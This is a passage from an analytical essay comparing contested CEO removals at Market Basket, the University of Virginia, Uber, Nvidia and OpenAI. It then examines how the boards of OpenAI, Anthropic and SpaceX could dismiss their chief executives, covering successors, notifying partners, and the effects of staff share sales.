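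After mediation failed, the board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September. It had its lawsuit ready, and the court stamped Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025) at 10:37pm that day. By asking a judge to confirm the dismissal, the directors avoided months in which Demoulas could have told employees that he was still the rightful chief executive.

They had been less ready with a successor. For the 15 weeks of the suspension, a group of executives ran the company with nobody clearly in charge. The board then made Don Mulligan, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive. It never used Bebis, whose friendship with one of the sisters would have helped Demoulas argue that the sisters were seizing the company.

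Mulligan had worked beside Demoulas for decades, so he could easily have behaved as Murati did. But he took the job after the company had run without Demoulas for a summer, while Murati had to decide in about a day. Demoulas's paid leave gave Mulligan time to see whether the removal was likely to last.

### How the court and the staff responded

Laster upheld the dismissal on 20 April 2026. He applied the business judgment rule, under which a court leaves a decision alone if independent directors made it in good faith and with reasonable care. The directors could dismiss Demoulas despite his strong results, because they may also consider whether a chief executive accepts oversight and can work with the shareholders. They did not have to verify the walkout rumours before acting, because how much to investigate was itself a business decision.

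Lawyers for Demoulas also relied on older rulings that seemed to require a warning. In *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), three directors removed a chief executive who controlled most of the shareholder votes. The court cancelled his removal because, had he seen the draft resolutions, he could have blocked them by first replacing one of the three. An appeal court later vacated that decision for unrelated reasons. Laster wrote that the decision was wrong if it meant boards must give such a person time to pre-empt them.

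*There's Only One Boss* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, says the question is now whether the board actively deceived a director, not whether it gave advance warning. A board can therefore keep quiet about a planned dismissal but cannot safely lie about a meeting's purpose. Hachigian came close to lying when he said that a private session about Demoulas concerned "a family matter", but the judge accepted this as loosely true.

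A ruling like this protects directors from having a court reverse their decision, which was not the problem OpenAI faced. The reaction of Market Basket's staff mattered more. Laster describes rumours of a walkout, pressure on employees and a call for a boycott in 2025, but no repeat of the earlier mass walkout. He also found that the company was performing well without Demoulas.

There are several possible reasons for this, and we cannot tell from this case how much each one mattered. The suspensions removed the likely organisers. Paid leave gave the staff less to protest about than a dismissal would have. The retired executive may also have been right that employees did not want a second fight, in which case the preparations achieved less than they seem to have.

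Ownership may matter most. The 2014 walkout worked by making the cousins want to sell. Collins valued the company at $4.8 billion or more in 2024, so buying out the three sisters would have cost Demoulas roughly $2.9 billion, and they were not offering to sell. Employees deciding whether to risk their jobs for him would have had trouble seeing how he could win.

After the ruling, his spokesperson still called the removal a coup but said he would not appeal, because courts "overwhelmingly favor decisions made by a board", according to Boston 25 News. Days later, the company promoted Chuck Casassa to president. Unlike the outsiders of 2014, Casassa had worked there for 50 years, starting as a bagger at 14. Food Trade News' *Market Basket Announces Management Changes* (2026) reported that he had spent more than three decades as a store manager. Mulligan retired, and Mass Market Retailers' *Market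 Basket names Chuck Casassa president* noted that the company did not name a new chief executive.

### The University of Virginia, 2012

Two years before Market Basket's first attempt, an effort to dismiss the University of Virginia's president, Teresa Sullivan, quickly failed. On 8 June 2012 the head of the university's governing board, Helen Dragas, and her deputy told Sullivan that they had the votes to remove her, and Sullivan agreed to resign. Dragas had gathered support from members one by one, and the full board had not met to discuss the removal.

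The public announcement two days later attributed the departure to a difference of philosophy and said the university had to change faster. Professors could not tell what Sullivan had done wrong, and the faculty senate voted no confidence in the board's leaders. Thousands of people rallied on campus. Sullivan was due to stay in office until August, so she was still president while her supporters protested.

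The chairman of the business school's foundation, who was not on the board, told colleagues in an email that he had heard about the plan weeks before. When the email leaked, many people concluded that rich alumni had arranged the removal, and he resigned. A board can justify giving early notice to a partner with a contract as business, but telling a wealthy supporter and not the professors looked like a conspiracy.

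The board had not chosen an interim president beforehand. It appointed Carl Zeithaml, dean of the undergraduate business school, in the early hours of 19 June, after an overnight meeting. Three days later he suspended his involvement because the opposition was so strong. OpenAI's interim choices, Murati and Shear, would later back away too.

Virginia's governor, who appointed the board's members, then told them to settle the matter on 26 June or he would ask all of them to resign. They voted unanimously that day to reinstate Sullivan, who stayed until 2018.

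Few professors could have left within a week, and no rival was offering to hire them all. They still won, because somebody with power over the board was listening. Nobody had similar power over OpenAI's directors, but the company's staff could leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made leaving easier.

### Uber, 2017

Uber had none of the three preparations in good order when it lost its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, yet he did not return to the job. Kalanick resigned on the night of 20 June 2017 after five big investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, demanded it in a letter. He was already on leave, and the company had no chief operating officer or permanent finance chief who could take over. A committee of 14 executives ran Uber until the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, then head of the travel company Expedia, in late August.

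More than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking for Kalanick's return in some role, but they were less than a tenth of the staff. The investors' reasons for wanting him gone were already public, since other scandals and a former engineer's account of sexual harassment had been in the news since February.

The partners a board would normally worry about notifying were forcing the change themselves. They had good reason to reassure staff that their shares would keep their value. OpenAI's directors could not do the same without investors' support.

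Kalanick also kept a seat on the board and the right to fill others. Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued him in August over those seats, and in September he appointed two directors without consulting the rest of the board. The conflict eased only in January 2018, when an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank came with rules that gave every share one vote. A named successor would have spared Uber a confused summer but done little about Kalanick's power to appoint directors.

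### Nvidia, November 2026

The most recent case is Nvidia, the chipmaker and most valuable company in AI, which Jensen Huang had led since he co-founded it in 1993. On 8 November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, he told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate with a board investigation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) reported that the board had no reason to think that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets.

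Nvidia's directors expressed confidence in Jensen Huang, then accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it on the 12th. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported that Nvidia had no formal succession plan for his departure. The same site carried a Financial Times report that the board had been considering removing him, so it is uncertain whether anyone forced him out.

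Even without a formal plan, the board quickly named an interim chief executive. NVIDIA announced that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, had agreed to take the role, and that Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys, would be its first chair. It opened a search for a permanent successor and confirmed that it would publish its quarterly results on 17 November as planned. Kress and Jones both made statements, so employees and customers heard from the heads of both the company and the board, whereas OpenAI's board never settled who should speak for it.

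Nvidia's announcement gave no reason for Huang's resignation. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) noted that the announcement praised his contributions but did not quote him. Withholding a reason harmed Nvidia less than it had harmed OpenAI, because the press had already supplied an explanation, and Huang had told the staff about his conduct himself and was not asking for his job back.

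Nvidia's shares opened sharply lower on the 12th, by 12% or 14% depending on the report, then recovered most of the loss to close down 4.3% at $166.19. The quick appointment may not explain the recovery, because the price also reflected fears that Washington would tighten limits on sales to China, and the shares had already fallen heavily as the reports came out that week. The company lost about $515 billion in value over those days, according to Inquisitr.

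By early December Huang had been gone for less than a month, too short a time to judge whether Kress can keep Nvidia's senior engineers.

### The three preparations across six cases

| Case | Successor | Notice | Reasons given | Staff reaction | Ownership and control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, 2012 | None at first; interim stepped back after three days | One foundation chairman knew weeks before; faculty did not | Difference of philosophy | Protests, no-confidence vote | State university; governor appointed the board | Reinstated in 16 days |
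| Market Basket, 2014 | Two outsiders, named at once | None known | Withheld information from the board | Mass walkout | Cousins held a narrow majority, then sold | Back by the end of summer |
| Uber, 2017 | None; committee of 14 | Investors led the removal | Scandals already public | Petition by under a tenth | Five investors held about 40% of votes | Stayed out |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Insider with a day's warning, then an outsider | Microsoft, minutes before | "Not consistently candid" | Nearly all threatened to leave | Nonprofit board; investors had no vote | Back within a week |
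| Market Basket, 2025 | Group of executives, then finance chief | Sisters consulted over several years | Alleged walkout plan | No mass walkout recorded | Sisters held 61% | Still out after court ruling |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Finance chief, named the same day | None known | None, but Huang had admitted an affair | No revolt reported | Listed company | Resigned; has stayed out |

Having a named successor did not determine whether a removal held. The Market Basket board had two people ready in 2014 and its removal still failed, while Uber had nobody ready and its founder stayed out. The successors who lasted faced few people fighting to bring the old chief executive back. Where many people were, the successor needed standing with the staff, and the outsiders at Market Basket and OpenAI had none.

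The effect of advance notice is harder to assess because none of these boards briefed an important business partner a few hours ahead, as OpenAI's directors could have done. The closest evidence is about whether owners supported the removal. At Uber and at Market Basket in 2025, the people with the most money at stake already did, so the chief executive could not easily recruit them. But that support did not last at Market Basket in 2014, where the cousins backed the dismissal until it began to ruin them and someone offered to buy their shares.

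The reasons given match the outcomes best. In all three failures, the board either complained about its own relationship with the chief executive or described the problem too vaguely for staff to judge it. In the three cases where the chief executive stayed out, people had heard about specific conduct from the board, the press or the chief executive.

Such a pattern could easily arise by chance in six cases. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the outcome and appears in three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six, so the chance that those three are exactly the departures that held is 1 in 20. If all five columns before the outcome in the table were irrelevant features of this kind, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would match the outcome perfectly would be 1 − (19/20)⁵, or about 23%. Two of the cases also come from the same company and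 the same family, which weakens the evidence further.

These six cases are also skewed toward famous ones, because a dismissal that provokes a revolt gets more coverage and is remembered longer than a quiet one. The large statistical studies counted hundreds of forced departures, most of which nobody outside the industry would remember. Half of these six removals failed, but the true failure rate is surely far lower.

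Two of the three departures that lasted were also resignations. Huang did not publicly fight to return, and Kalanick agreed to resign before he began fighting over the board. The second Market Basket case is the only contested dismissal that lasted, so it deserves the most weight as a model for what OpenAI's directors attempted.

Even that model would transfer badly to an AI company in one respect, because a competitor may be ready to hire the staff who leave. A grocery worker who walks out loses wages and hopes to return to the same store, and no competitor in 2025 was offering to hire all 30,000 workers at their existing pay. Market Basket's directors could therefore suspend the organisers and wait out a summer of protests. If OpenAI's directors had suspended Brockman and the most loyal researchers along with Altman, they would have given Microsoft the people it most wanted to hire.

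## What a removal plan would need at AI companies today

In late 2026 the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic could each dismiss their chief executive, although both would probably face a fight. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June 2026 under rules that let Musk veto his own dismissal, so its board could not remove him without his consent.

### Musk's veto at SpaceX

According to the SpaceX filing quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), only the holders of most Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or board member. Musk holds most of the Class B shares. When other Class B holders sell, their shares become ordinary Class A shares unless Musk buys them, so his majority is likely to grow over time.

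Fortune (2026) put Musk's share of all SpaceX votes at 79%, while Axios put it at 85%. The lower figure seems to come from *Letter to SpaceX re*, which Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials responsible for public pension funds, wrote from press reports before SpaceX published its filing. The difference doesn't affect the veto, which depends on Class B alone. The officials called Musk "unfireable without his own consent" and said the terms were more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap.

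Many technology founders have extra votes, but their boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss them, as a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle explained. A dismissed founder with enough votes can replace the directors, but that takes time, and somebody else runs the company in the meantime. SpaceX is an exception, because its directors could not dismiss its chief executive in the first place.

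The directors still need an emergency succession plan in case Musk dies or falls ill. They could also ask him to resign. Governance experts told Reuters that the full effect of the rule would depend on SpaceX's founding documents, so the directors may be able to suspend Musk or give his duties to others while he keeps the title, but it would be unwise to base a removal plan on that. A named successor, a briefed partner and a well-written announcement help with a removal only if the directors can create a vacancy.

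### Who has the votes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring on terms that kept the nonprofit in control. A company's own board normally chooses its chief executive, so OpenAI Group's directors would presumably be the ones to dismiss Altman, though the Foundation could replace them if it disagreed.

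That second layer may add little, because some people sit on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY had joined OpenAI's "boards". No outsiders on the higher board could overrule directors who agreed with each other, but if one director wavered, as Sutskever did in 2023, there might be nobody independent to replace that director.

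Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission.

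Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing denies Anthropic's trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Dismissing Dario Amodei would therefore presumably be up to the directors. If a director chosen by the Trust backed down after the announcement, the trustees could replace him, which OpenAI's directors could not do with Sutskever. But the trustees could also back down themselves and replace the directors who had dismissed Amodei.

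A vacancy could also leave the Trust's directors short of a majority. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in early October, before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and investors with preferred shares had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had left the fourth empty since May. Suppose the Trust's directors all wanted to dismiss Amodei and the other three did not:

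| Who votes | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six directors | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Five, with Dario Amodei out of the room | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
| All seven, with the empty seat filled | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |

As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, which he obviously would in a vote on his own job. But a tied motion normally fails anyway, and the directors would not want the removal to depend on an argument about whether he had to recuse himself. The listing changed some of these rules, but under the S-1 the Trust is still promised a majority of the "authorized" seats, which include empty ones, so the trustees would need to fill any vacancy before a removal.

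### What Anthropic's founders could do in response

Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. His influence over shareholder votes comes from a company he set up with six other founders, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

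So if Amodei were dismissed, he might well stay on the board, as Travis Kalanick did at Uber. With his sister's support, he would need only two of the other five founders to control the vote on his seat. But Popular AI's summary refers to "continuing founders", so he might lose his vote among them once he no longer worked there. The other six founders could then split evenly, in which case the filing generally requires their votes to follow the Class A shareholders' vote.

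The founders cannot remove the Trust's directors with that share alone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of stock with votes on "certain limited matters", which is presumably how they would do it. If so, a staff revolt at Anthropic could have legal force, whereas OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave.

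Mowshowitz found that the Trust gains control of Anthropic once enough founders leave. A walkout by the founders would therefore strengthen the Trust's legal position but remove the people best able to run the company. The Trust's directors would do better to find out before a removal which founders would accept a new chief executive.

### Who could replace Altman

OpenAI's directors have fewer internal candidates for chief executive than they had at the start of 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran product and business, went on medical leave in April and stepped down in July to recover from a chronic illness (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery*, 2026). In August, Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months, and Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer for years, announced that he was leaving to start something new.

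Simo was probably the biggest loss for a removal plan. She already ran much of the company, and she had not taken a side in the 2023 crisis because she joined well after it. Lightcap would have been a doubtful choice because he was among the executives who pressed the old board to bring Altman back. Dresser had had little time to win over the staff.

Greg Brockman has taken over most of their responsibilities. He took on product when Simo went on leave, and then nearly all of OpenAI's commercial operations, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Verge. Altman is still chief executive, but Brockman runs the company day to day and reports only to Altman.

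Brockman would be an obvious stand-in if Altman fell ill, but a very risky choice after a contested dismissal. In 2023 he quit within hours of Altman's removal, before anyone had offered him another job. He might act differently now that he has much more authority to lose. But in a CNBC interview quoted by Parekh he said, "I'm a constant, Sam [Altman] is a constant", which suggests he is not preparing to take over if the board fires his friend.

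If Brockman left with Altman again, his departure would also do more damage than in 2023. Murati was then running research, product and safety, so OpenAI could keep operating without its president. In late 2026 the directors would lose their chief executive and the person running daily operations at once. A removal plan at OpenAI therefore needs a second list, naming who would take over product, sales and Brockman's other teams. Those people might be easier to find than a chief executive, because they would only have to stay and would not have to defend the dismissal in public.

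Two possible interim chief executives are Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Bret Taylor, the chair. Friar was briefing investors on OpenAI's business in August, and finance chiefs took over at Nvidia and Market Basket. Taylor helped run Salesforce, and employees asked for him by name as a director in their 2023 letter, so he would start with more goodwill than Emmett Shear had. But he publicly defended Altman against Toner's criticisms in 2024 and would have to explain what had changed his mind. Both names are outside guesses, and neither person is known to have agreed to anything.

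Whoever took over would also have to raise money. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), prompted by Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, examines which of a leader's abilities a company depends on and how far it has prepared to lose them. It emphasises Altman's talent for turning laboratory research into something investors will pay for, beginning with his approach to Microsoft in 2018. Brockman is known as an engineer, so the directors might need to divide Altman's job between one person who runs the company and another who deals with investors.

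OpenAI does not seem to have publicly named a successor to Altman. *'Heroes have flaws'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Altman was asked in November 2026 whether Huang should return to Nvidia, he told the news site Semafor that he did not know enough to say, but that people still trusted Nvidia's guarantees. That is a reasonable answer about another company, but it does not indicate what he thinks OpenAI should do without him.

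### Who could replace Amodei

Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. She could take over quickly if her brother Dario, the chief executive, fell ill, but she is one of the people the directors could least rely on if they dismissed him. As chair, she also holds the post from which an independent director would normally organise a removal. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2023, when Brockman was both president and chairman, although he and Altman were friends rather than siblings.

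The Trust's directors would need one of themselves to lead private discussions and someone else to succeed Amodei. Another founder would have the best standing with the staff. Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah all helped start the company, and each has a vote in the founders' company. Persuading one of them to replace Amodei might bring over others, but there would be a considerable risk that Amodei heard of the approach the same day.

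Hastings, who led Netflix for more than two decades and is already a director, would be a safer person to ask. Researchers might accept him for a few months if one of the founders publicly supported him, but they probably would not accept him as the permanent head of an AI laboratory.

Anthropic is open about how much it relies on its founders as a group. In the filing, quoted by Wise, it justifies the seven founders' voting power by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing what OpenAI's staff posted online during the 2023 crisis.

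The provision that passes control to the Trust as founders leave is a kind of succession plan, but it covers voting power, not whose instructions employees would follow afterward. Anthropic may have a separate emergency plan for that. If it does, investors probably would not learn the chosen successor's name, since Cvijanović and colleagues found that companies never publicly identified their candidates.

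### Which partners to call

Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). According to the S-1, the main holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are its strategic business partners, presumably these two. If so, their position would be much like Microsoft's at OpenAI in 2023.

Calling Google would be harder because it builds rival models and competes with Anthropic for researchers. A director who phoned to ask for calm would also reveal that several hundred of the best people in the field might soon want new jobs. Google would have little reason to promise at that point not to recruit them, so Anthropic's directors would need to have that promise in a contract beforehand.

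Anthropic also has many suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who may have counted purchases as well as leases, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. With that much owed to them, suppliers would want to know quickly whether the new management intended to pay.

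The partners do not all need to hear in advance. If each person has a 3% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, telling two people at each of six partners adds a 31% risk that at least one of them talks. Telling two people each at Amazon and Google adds about 11%. The board could call the other suppliers as the announcement went out and reassure them about Anthropic's finances. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold any shares to the public.

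At OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon would probably come first, because both supply computing power and could hire staff in large numbers.

A stock market listing makes it harder to notify major shareholders in advance. American securities rules generally prevent a public company from giving important news to selected shareholders before everyone else, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic's directors would have to get that agreement from Amazon and Google before explaining why they were calling, and an alert executive would infer a good deal from an independent director's request for confidentiality. If the directors called after the stock market closed and made the announcement that same evening, anyone who took the hint would have little time to act on it.

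### When staff can sell their shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Dina reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. OpenAI had hoped to list too but has delayed its sale, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026).

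A stock market listing changes what employees lose if the board dismisses the chief executive. Suppose an engineer at a private company owns shares worth $2 million and is about to sell half of them for $1 million in a tender offer, which the investors will complete only if the chief executive returns. If the company were listed and she were free to sell, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $200,000, and she could sell all her shares for the remaining $1.8 million the same day. She would then have much less reason to sign a letter demanding that the directors resign.

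Staff get most of that benefit only if they can sell freely. If she could sell only 10% of her shares, she would get $180,000 after the fall, and the other $1.62 million would depend on what happened next. Until the restrictions end, Anthropic's employees in some ways resemble OpenAI's in 2023 more than the staff of an established public company.

Being able to sell shares also makes it easier for employees to leave. Someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can afford to resign on principle, or to follow a chief executive she admires to an unfunded start-up. Only the shares she has not yet earned would hold her back, and a rival could offer to replace those. So a listing probably weakens the staff's financial reason to fight a removal while making any threat to quit more believable. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

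Everyone could also watch the share price. Anthropic's staff could follow it minute by minute, as OpenAI's could follow the number of signatures on the employee letter. Early prices can be very misleading. Nvidia's shares regained most of their opening loss on the day it announced Huang's resignation, but an employee judging the company's prospects early that morning would have seen only the fall. This is another reason for a board to announce a dismissal in the evening, so that staff and investors can hear its explanation before trading resumes.

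Public companies must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but they do not have to give a reason, and Nvidia did not. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company generally has to disclose the disagreement. A director allied with the dismissed chief executive could therefore resign to force the company to disclose some of the dispute. Staff memos would also need more care. Lightcap's 2023 memo embarrassed OpenAI's board when it leaked, but at a listed company investors might trade on such a memo and sue if it turned out to be wrong.

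Ordinary shareholders would have little direct say. Anthropic warns them in its filing that they cannot change the outcome of an election "regardless of how they vote". They could propose that the board adopt a written succession policy, as LIUNA did at Whole Foods, but the founders could defeat the proposal.

The timing is harder at OpenAI. Dismissing Altman would almost certainly delay a listing, so employees waiting for one have a strong reason to keep him until it happens, much as they did with the tender offer in 2023. Delaying the dismissal until after the listing would carry the same legal risk as in 2023, because people who bought shares in the listing could sue if the directors had secretly been planning to remove him. Directors with serious doubts about Altman would do best to resolve them before OpenAI offers shares to the public. Otherwise they may have to wait until the company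 has listed and most staff can sell.
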